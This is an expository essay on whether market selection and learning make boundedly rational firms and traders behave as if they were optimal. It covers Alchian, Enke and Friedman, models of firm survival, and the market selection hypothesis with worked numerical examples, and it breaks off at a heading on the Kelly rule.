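# Do selection and learning make limited agents behave like optimal ones?

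## The argument from selection to optimal behavior

Economists, biologists and game theorists often describe firms, animals and people as if each took the best action available. A textbook firm, for example, produces the quantity that brings the most profit. Real firms, animals and people are *bounded agents*, which means they have limited information, memory or computing power and so cannot always find the best action. A real manager does not know next year's demand, and she could not solve the whole problem even if she did.

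One common defense of the textbook models is the *selection argument*. It holds that under competition, agents who do better by some criterion increase relative to those who do worse, so the agents who remain act as if they were optimal. If the inference holds, a theorist can study ideal agents and still predict what limited ones will do. The best-known statements of the argument come from three economists writing between 1950 and 1953, who agreed on less than later readers tend to assume.

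### What it takes to be optimal

An *optimal agent* maximizes expected utility with correct beliefs, or with beliefs as correct as its evidence allows. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A dry walk with free hands has a utility of 10 for her, a soaking has 0, and a walk with the umbrella has 6 in any weather. Her *belief* is the probability she gives to rain, and the *expected utility* of an action is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by that belief. If she puts rain at 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is more than 6, so she leaves it. But if it rains on half of such mornings, leaving it at home gives her an average utility of only 5. She maximized expected utility given her belief, but because that belief was wrong, she would have done better with the umbrella.

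Many choices have consequences spread over time, and there patience matters too. A *discount factor* is the weight an agent puts on next period's utility relative to this period's. With a factor of 0.9, a pleasure worth 10 next year counts as 9 today, and the same pleasure two years off counts as 8.1. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine these pieces to describe a trader who ranks plans by

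U = E[u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …],

where c₀, c₁ and so on are what the trader consumes at each date, u turns consumption into utility, β is the discount factor, and E averages over possible futures using the trader's own beliefs. Nothing in the formula makes those beliefs true. A trader can be perfectly rational in this sense and wrong about nearly everything.

An agent's best action may depend on what others do. A *strictly dominated strategy* does worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Taking the back road into town is an example if it takes ten minutes longer than the highway however the other drivers divide between the two. In contrast, the best side of the road to drive on is whichever side everyone else uses. Everyone keeping right is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only its own. Everyone keeping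 left is another.

An agent that cannot work out the best action in advance can still assess its choices afterwards. Suppose a commuter who switches between bus and train spends 4,000 minutes traveling over 100 days. Taking the train every day would have taken 3,700 minutes, and taking the bus every day 4,300. Her *regret* is the difference between her total and that of the best single fixed choice in hindsight, which is 300 minutes, or 3 minutes a day. Zero regret is a modest standard because it compares her only with fixed choices. If the train is slower than the bus only on Fridays, taking the bus on Fridays and the train on other days beats both fixed choices.

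### Alchian, Enke and Friedman

The economists' version of the argument grew out of a dispute about how businesses set prices. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, traces the dispute to 1939, when Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businessmen used a rule of thumb based on full costs. Economic theory assumed they used marginal analysis, expanding output until the cost of one more unit equaled the revenue it brought. In 1946 Richard Lester and Fritz Machlup debated whether managers think in marginal terms. The economist Armen Alchian later called both positions irrelevant.

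Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that a firm cannot follow the instruction to maximize profit under uncertainty. Each action has a spread of possible outcomes, and the spreads overlap. One project may have a higher average return but a wider spread than another, so it makes no sense to ask which is "the maximum" before the results are known. The market instead sorts firms by their results. "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability," he wrote. The standard is relative, so the best firms succeed even if none does as well as it could.

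Alchian illustrated selection without foresight by imagining thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be traveling. If the gasoline moves to a different road, the pattern of traffic changes, although no traveler has changed course. He applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman truthfully tells an interviewer that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happened to use less labor per unit of capital now have a cost advantage and are more likely to survive, so the average surviving firm uses less labor, as marginal analysis predicts.

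Stephen Enke, the colleague who had urged Alchian to write the argument up, went further in a 1951 article that Blume and Easley (2007) quote in *Market Competition and Selection*. He argued that if firms compete actively rather than operating as isolated monopolies, the only ones that survive in the long run are those that by luck or skill have optimized "almost or completely". Economists can therefore predict totals "as if each and every firm knew how to secure maximum long-run profits". The reasoning seems to be that competition makes survival harder. When one bakery finds a cheaper way to bake and expands, the price of bread falls, and a method that used to earn a small profit now makes a loss. If this happens often enough, only the best method avoids a loss. But the bakeries are competing only against the best existing bakery, so Enke's conclusion holds only if that bakery is close to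 the best possible one.

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, wanted instead to establish that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, whether or not its assumptions are realistic. He argued that firms behave as if they were maximizing expected returns with full knowledge of costs and demand, just as leaves grow around a tree as if each one sought the most sunlight, and an expert billiard player shoots as if he knew the geometry and the physics. The cause of a firm's behavior may be "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". If the behavior happens to agree with maximization, the firm prospers and gains the means to expand. If it does not, the firm loses resources and needs outside money to survive. A theorist may therefore assume maximization, because the assumption "summarizes appropriately the conditions for survival". Friedman put more weight,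 however, on the many applications in which, he said, the hypothesis had not been contradicted, a record he admitted was very hard to document.

Alchian claims that the relatively better firms survive, Enke claims that strong competition leaves firms that nearly optimize, and Friedman claims that theorists may therefore assume maximization. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes Friedman's claim as the extreme form of the argument, which seems right. Readers often confuse these claims. Econlib's biographical entry on Alchian, for example, says he argued that surviving companies are those whose managers "came close to maximizing profits", which is Enke's claim. Alchian himself warned that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in expecting behavior to converge on the action that someone with perfect foresight would have chosen. His own predictions concern the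 direction of change, and they require only comparing existing firms with one another.

### Three claims inside "as if optimal"

The phrase covers at least three claims:

- each surviving agent is optimal;
- the aggregate (prices, quantities, averages) looks as it would if agents were optimal;
- agents settle into equilibrium with one another.

Aggregate behavior can be optimal even when individual behavior is not, so an argument for one is not yet an argument for the other. If half the households in a town buy one loaf too many each week and the other half buy one too few, total demand for bread is the same as if every household had bought the right amount, even though no selection has taken place. Blume and Easley therefore treat averaging as a separate defense of rational models, alongside learning and selection. Alchian's wage example is also about an average. Levallois argues that Alchian's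 reasoning was statistical first and biological second, closer to the physics of gases, where one can predict the behavior of the whole without following any particle. When the economist Edith Penrose attacked his use of biology, Alchian replied that the theory did not depend on it.

Even when only profit-maximizing firms survive, the economy may not reach the equilibrium that a textbook would predict for such firms. In the model in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002), only profit-maximizing firms last, yet prices and output can keep cycling without ever reaching that equilibrium.

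Equilibrium requires agents' beliefs to match each other's behavior, which individual good sense alone cannot ensure. Suppose a driver from London and a driver from Paris meet on an island lane with no signs, and each has only ever seen people drive as they do at home. The London driver keeps left and the Paris driver keeps right, so they collide, even though each chose the best side given a belief that fit all the evidence they had. Selection that removes careless drivers one at a time may or may not bring the remaining drivers' beliefs into line with each other's behavior.

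### Changing shares and changing minds

Suppose a town has ten bakeries, five with efficient ovens and five with wasteful ones, and a few years later every bakery in town has an efficient oven. The wasteful five may have gone bankrupt, which would be *selection*, where agents' shares change but the agents themselves do not. Or their owners may have seen the efficient ovens across the street and bought their own, which would be *learning*, where the agents themselves change. The share of efficient ovens rises from 50% to 100% in both cases, so you can't tell from that share alone which one happened.

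Friedman's examples mix selection with learning. As *A Tale of Two Classics* points out, genetic evolution positioned the leaves, long practice trained the billiard player, and the profitable company remained after other firms were eliminated. Alchian distinguished the two processes, writing that survivors may seem to have adapted to the environment when in fact the environment has adopted them. But he did not think real firms were blind, so he also allowed for learning. In his account, firms copy the visible habits of successful firms, such as conventional markups, and sometimes copy imperfectly and find something better by accident. In his parallel with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

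Alchian was more doubtful that trial and error would lead agents to the optimum. The agent must be able to tell whether a trial succeeded, which means comparing its result with what other actions would have brought. Each step toward the optimum must also be an improvement. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of the rock it is on, Alchian wrote, but it may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. He thought the evidence that economic life meets these two conditions "overwhelmingly unfavorable". In a changing environment even the comparison becomes unreliable, since a better result this year may only mean that conditions were better. Selection does not require agents to meet either condition, but it does require a supply of varied agents, many of whom fail.

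Whether learning or shifts of wealth between traders matter more in a given market depends partly on how fast each works. Blume and Easley suggest in their 2008 survey that in a slow market, such as housing in Ithaca, New York, people may learn from one another faster than they trade, so learning has the larger effect on long-run outcomes. In developed financial markets, trading may be much faster than learning, and they expect shifts of wealth to matter more.

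### Koopmans's objection, and five questions

The economist Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 to how theorists were using this argument. If the penalty for departing from maximization is our basis for believing in it, he wrote in a passage that Blume and Easley quote in their 2002 paper, then "we should postulate that basis itself", rather than start from the maximizing behavior that the penalty produces "in certain circumstances". Selection may yield maximizers under some conditions and not others, and a theorist who starts by assuming maximizers cannot tell from the theory whether the right conditions hold.

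Friedman could answer that a shortcut needs no further justification if its predictions succeed, but he insists in the same essay that a hypothesis must include a statement of where it works. The formula for a falling body, for example, works for a ball dropped from a roof but fails for a feather. Friedman admits that he does not know the circumstances in which his hypothesis about leaves works. The obvious way to look for such circumstances is to model the selection process. Hodgson (1994) recounts in *Optimisation and Evolution* that Sidney Winter, in a 1964 critique of Friedman, tried to identify the circumstances in which selection would favor maximizers. Anyone who models selection, whether of firms or of anything else, has to answer five questions.

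*Is the optimal behavior among the variants?* Selection can favor optimal behavior only if somebody tries it. In Alchian's example of travelers leaving Chicago, every car runs out of gasoline if nobody takes the one road with gas stations. He distinguished the probability that a type of behavior appears from the probability that it survives once it has appeared, and he saw no general reason why behavior that is likely to survive should also be likely to appear. Enke's conclusion requires optimal behavior to be likely both to appear and to survive.

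The argument must also specify the selection criterion, the quantity that decides who gains ground. Imagine a thousand bold firms and a thousand cautious ones, each starting with one unit of capital. Every year a bold firm doubles its capital with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses everything, while a cautious firm grows by 10% for certain. After ten years about six bold firms remain, compared with all thousand cautious ones. Yet the bold firms' expected total capital is about 6,190 units, while the cautious firms hold about 2,590. The phrase "those who do better survive" leaves open whether "better" refers to the number of surviving firms, which favors caution, or to expected capital, which favors boldness. Relative position also matters. *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989) argues that a firm that sacrifices some profit can outlast its profit-maximizing rivals if the move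 hurts them more.

Selection also requires that gains carry over to the next round. Friedman's successful firm prospers and expands, but if its owners spend the profits, it does not expand and selection stalls. The behavior must persist too, which is a problem if it comes from Friedman's "random chance, or whatnot." A firm that chose well this year by tossing a coin will toss again next year with more money, so its growth does not spread good choices. In Richard Nelson and Winter's 1982 book, which Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) describe as applying variation, replication and selection to firms, routines play the role that genes play in biology. Routines are standing ways of doing things, and they last long enough for selection to act on them.

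The most profitable behavior can change as the population changes. Food trucks that park outside an office tower may make good money at first, but as they prosper and multiply, parking by the playground becomes the better plan. Nelson and Winter listed this among the difficulties with using evolution to support orthodox theory. They noted that the most profitable decision rule may depend on market conditions, which change as successful firms grow. Selection can then lead to a mixture of behaviors or cycle among them.

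Finally, *is selection fast compared with chance and with change in the environment?* If the gasoline moves to a new road every hour, the travelers still moving at any moment are mostly those who happened to be on the right road. Even when the environment doesn't change, luck can look like skill for a very long time. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. After a thousand years, with heirs taking over the game, a dozen or so remain, because the chance that a pair is still playing falls only as the inverse square root of the number of tosses. A business that has lasted a century may therefore owe its age to skill or to luck, and Alchian argued that nobody can tell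 which without knowing how many businesses started alongside it, and how much and how often each one staked.

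## Competition among firms

The simplest way for competition to favor profitable firms is through their own savings. If firms cannot borrow, each one buys this year's labor and materials with money it kept from last year's sales. A firm that earned more can buy more, and its share of the industry's capital grows. Winter (1964) analyzed this retained-earnings mechanism in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*. Winter (1971) modeled how firms innovate, grow and die in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Nelson and Winter modeled firms that follow decision rules and search for better ones, but cannot calculate the best action.

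These models can still end with an industry that looks as if every firm maximized profit. Suppose one firm's rule earns 10% a year on capital, every other firm's rule earns 8%, and they all reinvest everything. If the firm with the better rule starts with 1% of the industry's capital, it has about 6% after a century, half after 250 years, and eventually nearly all of it. This is slow, but the firm's share keeps growing as long as its rule earns more than the others. Blume and Easley trace Nelson and Winter's result to the assumptions that prices are fixed and that all firms have access to the same technology. Under these assumptions, one rule is the most profitable at every date, however large the firms using it become.

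The owners' patience matters too, because money they spend on themselves is money the firm can't reinvest. In a 2002 model, Blume and Easley let owners choose how much to take out. Survival depends on the owner's discount factor multiplied by the firm's rate of return. In their examples, an owner with a discount factor of 0.90 reinvests 90% of revenue. If her firm turns $1 of inputs into $1.20 of revenue, she puts $1.08 back. A more patient owner, with a factor of 0.95, puts back $1.10 even if his less efficient firm makes only $1.16, so his firm grows faster than hers. The theorem that profit maximizers drive out other firms with the same technology therefore requires owners who are equally patient.

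### Profit maximizers that run out of money

Blume and Easley's model has no randomness. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, study a firm whose earnings fluctuate randomly around a positive average. The firm's reserve is its starting capital plus its total earnings, minus its owner's total withdrawals, and the firm fails if the reserve hits zero. They define profit as the expected discounted value of the withdrawals. If they had used earnings instead, the firm would maximize profit by never paying anything out.

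The owner chooses whether to withdraw a dollar or leave it in the firm. When the reserve is small, a dollar left in is worth more than a dollar paid out, because it may save the firm from ruin. As the reserve grows, that protection becomes less valuable, until at some level, which Dutta and Radner call b\*, a dollar is worth the same either way. A profit-maximizing owner withdraws nothing until the reserve exceeds b\*, and then withdraws only the excess.

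The reserve therefore never rises above b\*, however well the business does. Each time it is at b\*, there is some chance that a run of losses will take it to zero before it recovers, so the firm is certain to fail eventually. If that chance is 1%, the firm has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred such episodes and a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand.

A firm that lets its reserve grow without limit can do better. Suppose earnings average m a year with variance s, the owner withdraws a constant w a year, and the firm starts with a reserve of y. If w is less than m, the probability that the firm never fails is

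1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s).

Suppose a firm earns an average of $1 million a year, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and pays out $500,000 a year. It has a 63% chance of lasting forever if it starts with a reserve of $4 million, and a 95% chance if it starts with $12 million. Its owner gives up some profit for this chance of survival. The owner of a firm that is certain to fail hasn't made a mistake, since she has taken out the money she wanted by the time it fails.

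An entrepreneur can give up some profit and still attract investors if the business could return more than they require. If it could return $1.30 on each dollar and investors will accept $1.10, the entrepreneur can use the other 20 cents as he likes, including as a cushion against losses. Dutta and Radner show that such a gap exists if few firms share the highest potential return, or if starting a firm involves no unrecoverable costs. They then let new firms enter at regular intervals. The firms that will last forever accumulate, while profit maximizers fail about as fast as new ones arrive, so the maximizers' share of all firms goes to zero.

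Owners could refinance a failing firm instead of letting it go bankrupt, but Dutta and Radner reply that if refinancing gets more expensive with each crisis, owners eventually scrap the firm. Letting rivals copy the best technology after a delay doesn't help the selection argument much either. The argument works in their model if copying is unlimited and instantaneous, but then investors never fund a non-maximizer in the first place.

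I would be more cautious about competition for customers, which the model leaves out.

Dutta and Radner's preliminary work on competition suggests that it guarantees neither that profit maximizers outlast other firms nor that they fail. Even a firm that is certain to fail eventually may survive for a very long time. A firm with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin each year lasts ten thousand years on average, and other causes of failure would matter far more over any period that an economist could observe.

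### When prices depend on who has the capital

Nelson and Winter's result depended on fixed prices, but a growing firm sells more, which pushes down its price. Blume and Easley's 2002 model includes this effect. In their first example, two firms make two goods, say sausages and buns, from the same input. Firm 1 makes mostly sausages, and firm 2 makes almost only buns. Both maximize profit and pay for inputs out of last period's revenue.

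If firm 1 has too much capital, it makes too many sausages. People want sausages and buns together, so the price of sausages collapses, firm 1 takes a large loss, and there are too many buns the next period. In one version of the example, the economy is in equilibrium when firm 1 has 53% of the capital. If firm 1 starts with 60%, the model's equation gives it 40% the next period, then 81%, then 33%. The swings never die out, so capital stays misallocated between the firms even though each firm does the best it can with what it has.

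The economy is unstable only if buyers are reluctant to substitute one good for the other. In Blume and Easley's model, it settles down to the textbook equilibrium if a 10% rise in the relative price of sausages reduces the ratio of sausages to buns that people buy by more than about 4%. As buyers' response weakens below that threshold, the economy first alternates between two states, then among four, and eventually becomes chaotic.

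With more firms, selection can remove the efficient ones. Blume and Easley's second example has four, which make the following from one unit of input:

| Firm | Sausages | Buns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

An efficient economy would use only firms 1 and 2. For instance, giving 30% of the input to firm 1 and 70% to firm 2 yields 0.335 sausages and 0.73 buns, which is more of each than firm 4 makes. Yet when sausages and buns are nearly useless without each other, only firms 3 and 4 survive. This can happen because returns compound. A firm that gains 50% and then loses 50% has 75% of its capital left, while one that gains 10% and then loses 10% has 99%. Firm 4 makes a reasonable amount of both goods, so a collapse in one price hurts it less than it hurts a specialist.

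If firms 1 and 2 merged, the new firm could divide its capital correctly and would drive out the others. Without a merger, even a well-funded newcomer can fail. In simulations where firms 3 and 4 already occupy the market, an entrepreneur who enters with firm 1's superior technology and a third of the capital loses all of that capital.

Outside investors could solve the problem by moving money to wherever it will earn the most. If they all forecast prices correctly, they will do this, and inefficient firms will never operate. But as Blume and Easley point out, no real selection then takes place, because investors fund only efficient firms from the start. If investors disagree, an inefficient firm lasts as long as someone with money believes in it, so its survival depends on selection among investors.

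### Orderly markets without selection

An industry can also look rational without any selection of firms or customers. Gary Becker made this argument in a 1962 article, *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*. If households each have $100 and divide it at random between bread and other goods, they spend an average of $50 on bread, which buys 50 loaves at $1 each. If the price doubles and they still choose at random, they buy an average of 25 loaves. Demand falls when the price rises, as textbook theory predicts, because people can't spend money they don't have. This budget limit explains why demand falls, but it doesn't mean the households choose well.

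In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the human traders in a laboratory market with programs that made random bids and offers. Each buyer had a value for the good and each seller had a cost, and a trade took place when a bid met an offer. Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders obtained. Forbidding the programs to buy above their values or sell below their costs raised efficiency to nearly 100%, about what human traders achieved.

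The constraint helps so much because it rules out every trade that destroys value, and random bidding eventually finds most of the good ones. If a buyer who values a good at $5 gets it from a seller whose cost is $9, for example, the trade destroys $4, whatever the price. But the constraint also builds in some of the reasoning traders would otherwise have to do, since a trader can obey it only if she knows what the good is worth to her. It is reasonable to assume she knows this for a sandwich, but much less so for a share in a company.

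Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten raised a different objection in 1997, arguing that the random traders' prices approach the equilibrium price only when the supply and demand curves have a suitable shape. In other markets, they argued, traders need at least a simple way of adjusting to what they observe. High efficiency therefore doesn't show that prices are close to equilibrium.

### How strong is selection among real firms?

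Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, which suggests that competition doesn't quickly remove inefficient ones. Chad Syverson's 2011 survey, *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that within a narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity typically makes almost twice as much as one at the 10th from the same measured inputs. Studies of China and India have found ratios above five to one. Some of the gap may come from differences in inputs that the data miss, such as workers' skill, but the gaps also tend to persist from year to year, so they aren't just noise.

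Selection may still favor better firms, as predicted. Syverson's survey also reports that more productive plants are more likely to survive and grow. The productivity gaps are evidence against Enke's claim that competition leaves only firms that nearly optimize, but they are compatible with Alchian's weaker claim that competition favors firms that do better than their rivals. Many new firms are unproductive, and they keep arriving, so an industry can have a long tail of poor performers even while competition steadily removes them.

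Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson separated plants' physical output from their prices in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), and concluded that survival depends on profitability, which reflects demand as well as efficiency. A plant with loyal customers can therefore outlast a more productive one. Economists also can't simply infer efficiency from survival. *Economic Darwinism During Recessions* (2007) raises the possibility that imitators erode an efficient pioneer's advantage until the pioneer fails.

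The strength of selection can also change. Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and colleagues found in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020) that more productive American businesses still tended to grow faster than less productive ones, but by a smaller margin than in the 1980s.

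## How a complete market rewards accurate beliefs

Selection among firms depends partly on selection among investors, so it matters whether investors' mistakes lose influence over time. The economist Paul Cootner argued in 1964 that they should, in a passage that Blume and Easley quote. If one group of traders consistently forecast stock prices better than the rest, he reasoned, they would accumulate wealth, their forecasts would carry more weight, and the price would move closer to the true value. This is the *market selection hypothesis*, the claim that markets shift wealth to traders with accurate beliefs, so that prices come to reflect those beliefs.

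Economists need an argument of this kind because rational traders can still hold wrong beliefs, and a market of such traders could produce almost any pattern of prices.

### Arrow securities and complete markets

Suppose every month is either wet or dry. An *Arrow security* pays $1 if a given state of the world occurs and nothing otherwise. Here, one security pays if next month is wet and the other pays if it is dry. Anyone who holds both is sure to get $1, so their prices add up to $1 if we ignore interest.

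A market is *complete* if traders can arrange any pattern of payoffs across the possible states. They can do this without Arrow securities if they have enough other assets to combine. Suppose a bond pays $1 whatever the weather, and a share in an umbrella maker pays $3 after a wet month and $1 after a dry one. A trader who buys half a share and borrows half a bond receives $1.50 or $0.50 from the share and owes $0.50 either way. This leaves her with $1 if the month is wet and nothing if it is dry, which is what the "wet" security pays. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) points out that the same kind of conversion works for any complete set of assets. Two people who disagree about the weather can therefore always bet on exactly what they disagree about in a complete market.

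If wet months also brought poor harvests, people would pay extra for the "wet" security as insurance, and its price would exceed the probability of rain even if everyone knew that probability. Blume and Easley rule this out by assuming that the economy's total income is the same in every state. If all traders then share one belief, the price equals the probability they give to the state. When 60% of months are wet, the correct price of the "wet" security is therefore 60 cents.

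### Betting in proportion to beliefs

Blume and Easley's leading example has two states and traders whose beliefs never change. Suppose each month is wet with probability 0.6, independently of earlier months. Mira believes the probability is 0.6, and Tom believes it is 0.5. They are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, so doubling their consumption adds the same amount of utility however rich they are. Each month they consume the same fixed fraction of their wealth and invest the rest.

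To see how such a trader invests, suppose she has w dollars to invest, believes the probability of rain is p, and puts a fraction α of her money into the "wet" security at price q. She will have αw/q dollars if it rains and (1 − α)w/(1 − q) if it doesn't. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, her expected utility is

p log α + (1 − p) log(1 − α) + terms that do not depend on α.

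This is highest when α = p. She therefore divides her money in proportion to her beliefs, whatever the price.

If Mira and Tom each invest $100, Mira puts $60 on wet and $40 on dry, while Tom puts $50 on each. As at a racetrack, the holders of the winning tickets share the whole $200. There are 200 "wet" tickets, each paying $1 if the wet outcome occurs, and the two traders have spent $110 on them, so each ticket costs 55 cents. That price is the average of their beliefs, 0.6 and 0.5. If one trader were richer, that trader's belief would count for more, because the price is always the average belief weighted by wealth.

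If the month is wet, Mira's $60 turns into $109.09 and Tom's $50 into $90.91. If it is dry, she has $88.89 and he has $111.11. They paid the same prices, so the prices cancel when we compare them:

new wealth ratio = old wealth ratio × (probability Mira gave to what happened) ÷ (probability Tom gave to it).

A wet month multiplies Mira's wealth relative to Tom's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a dry month multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

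### The price as a Bayesian forecast

*Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, adjusts the probabilities of two competing hypotheses in the same way. Suppose a statistician thinks Mira's 0.6 and Tom's 0.5 are equally likely to be the true probability of a wet month. After a wet month, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on Mira's hypothesis by 0.6/0.5, which raises its probability from 50% to 54.5%, the same as the rise in Mira's share of the traders' wealth. The statistician now puts the chance of another wet month at 0.545 × 0.6 + 0.455 × 0.5, or about 0.555, which matches the "wet" security's new price of 55.5 cents.

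The two stay equal in every later month. Each trader's share of wealth equals the probability the statistician currently assigns to that trader's hypothesis, and the initial shares correspond to her initial probabilities. Blume and Easley therefore describe the market as a Bayesian learner. The price responds to the evidence as if someone had learned from it, although neither Mira nor Tom has learned anything. The exact match depends on logarithmic utility and equal patience, but the long-run result is more general.

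The same rule multiplies a single trader's wealth share each month by the probability she gave to what happened, divided by the market price of that outcome. Traders who forecast better than the wealth-weighted average gain share from the others. Biologists use equations of the same form, the *replicator dynamics*, in which a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. The economist Thomas Norman derives these dynamics for consumption shares in a market where traders have logarithmic utility.

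### How slowly accuracy pays

Mira's advantage is easiest to measure in logarithms, because repeated multiplication becomes addition. A wet month adds log 1.2 ≈ 0.182 to the log of her wealth relative to Tom's, and a dry month subtracts 0.223. On average she gains

0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 ≈ 0.020

a month. After 100 months the log ratio averages about 2.0, which corresponds to Mira being about 7.5 times as rich as Tom. But a run of dry months can easily outweigh so small an advantage. Tom is still ahead if at most 55 of the 100 months were wet, and the chance of that is about 18%. After 500 months, or nearly 42 years, it is still about 1%.

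Halving Tom's mistake makes selection about four times slower. If he believed 0.55 instead of 0.5, Mira would gain only about 0.005 a month and would need almost 400 months to reach the same typical lead. But smaller mistakes also distort the price less. With Tom at 0.5 and the two equally rich, the security costs 55 cents when it should cost 60. By the time Mira is 7.5 times as rich, it costs 58.8 cents.

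The speed of selection depends on how often there are new outcomes to bet on. If Mira and Tom traded the same monthly bet a thousand times a day, they would still get only one new piece of evidence a month about who was right. Fast trading therefore speeds up selection only if there are also many outcomes to bet on, which qualifies Blume and Easley's expectation that shifts of wealth matter most in markets where people trade quickly. Traders with more accurate beliefs may also die before they get rich. This happens in the model in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), where prices reflect the beliefs of people who were right in the past.

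### Relative entropy and the survival index

Mira's average monthly gain of 0.020 is the *relative entropy* of Tom's belief, a measure of how far a believed probability distribution is from the true one. If the true probability of state s is ρ(s) and trader i believes it is ρᵢ(s), the relative entropy is

I(ρᵢ) = Σ ρ(s) log[ρ(s)/ρᵢ(s)],

where the sum runs over all the states. It is zero if the belief is correct and positive otherwise.

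Errors of the same size can have different relative entropies. When the truth is 0.6, a belief of 0.3 has a relative entropy of 0.19, while a belief of 0.9 has one of 0.31, though both are off by 30 percentage points. The trader who believes 0.9 bets only a tenth of her money on an outcome that happens 40% of the time. If she believed that dry months were impossible, her relative entropy would be infinite, and the first dry month would ruin her because she would have bet nothing on it.

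Patience can compensate for bad forecasts, just as a firm owner's patience could compensate for inefficiency. Blume and Easley combine the two in the *survival index*:

survival index = log(discount factor) − relative entropy of beliefs.

Suppose Mira's discount factor is 0.95 and Tom's is 0.98. Mira's belief is correct, so her index is log 0.95 ≈ −0.051. Tom's index is log 0.98 ≈ −0.020, minus 0.020 for his inaccurate belief, which gives −0.040. Because his index is higher, Tom will eventually have nearly everything, and the price will settle at 50 cents. Being the better forecaster guarantees winning only when the traders are equally patient.

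A trader *vanishes* if her share of consumption or wealth goes to zero, *survives* if it does not, and *dominates* if it goes to one. According to Beker's (2016) lecture slides, *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity*, economists did not know reasonably general conditions for the market selection hypothesis until 2000. Sandroni (2000) proved in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that among equally patient traders who choose how much to save, the market drives out those who make inaccurate predictions and favors those who make accurate ones.

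Accuracy here requires more than good short-term forecasts. Beker gives the example of a coin that always lands heads and a trader who, in period t, puts the chance of heads at 1 − 1/t. His forecasts for the next toss become almost perfect, yet he remains certain that tails will come up someday. His wealth relative to that of a logarithmic trader who knows the truth is multiplied by 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. After period 100 it is a hundredth of its starting value, and it keeps falling toward zero.

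Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to every *Pareto-optimal* allocation, one in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Trade in a complete market always leads to such an allocation. In the basic version of their theorem, the states are independent draws from a fixed distribution, each trader has a fixed belief about that distribution, and no trader rules out a state that can occur. The theorem holds that, with probability one, every trader whose survival index is below the highest in the market vanishes. It requires:

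- complete markets;
- a total endowment (the economy's income) that neither grows without limit nor shrinks toward zero;
- traders who maximize expected utility that is *time-separable*, meaning that utility is a discounted sum over dates, as in the formula given earlier for an optimal trader. Each unit of consumption must also become more valuable without limit as consumption approaches zero.

A similar index works when next month's weather depends on this month's. It averages how wrong a trader's forecasts are after each kind of month, weighting each kind by how often it occurs. But if any of the listed conditions fails, traders with wrong beliefs may survive.

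### Why attitude to risk drops out

The theorem does not require logarithmic utility. The same traders survive whether they are reckless or timid, and their disagreement about the distant future shows why. Mira is certain that in the long run about 60% of months will be wet, and Tom is certain that about half will. Tom is therefore willing to give up everything he would have consumed in futures where about 60% of months are wet, in exchange for more in the futures he thinks possible. A complete market lets him make this trade, and he loses that consumption when about 60% of months do turn out to be wet.

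The proof makes this exact. A trader values a dollar at date t, after a particular sequence of wet and dry months, at her discount factor to the power t, times the probability P she gave that sequence, times her *marginal utility* u′(c), the value of a little more consumption when she already consumes c. She trades until this value is proportional to the price. Since both traders face the same prices, their values must keep a constant ratio k:

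β₁ᵗ P₁ u₁′(c₁) = k β₂ᵗ P₂ u₂′(c₂).

Rearranging gives

u₂′(c₂)/u₁′(c₁) = (1/k) (β₁/β₂)ᵗ (P₁/P₂).

The logarithm of the right-hand side, divided by t, approaches trader 1's survival index minus trader 2's, because over a long period each state occurs about as often as its true probability implies. If trader 1 has the higher index, the ratio of marginal utilities therefore grows without limit, so either trader 2's marginal utility goes to infinity or trader 1's goes to zero. Trader 1's can't go to zero, because she would have to consume ever more and the economy's total income is bounded. So trader 2's marginal utility goes to infinity, which means that his consumption goes to zero.

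Attitude to risk is part of the shape of u, which does not appear on the right-hand side, but it does affect how fast the losers lose. On a standard scale of risk aversion, logarithmic utility is 1. If Mira and Tom were both at 4, they would bet less on their disagreement, and in a typical run of 100 months her consumption relative to his would rise by a factor of about 1.65 rather than 7.5. So the theorem's long-run guarantee may matter little over a human lifetime, especially among cautious people.

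### The Kelly rule

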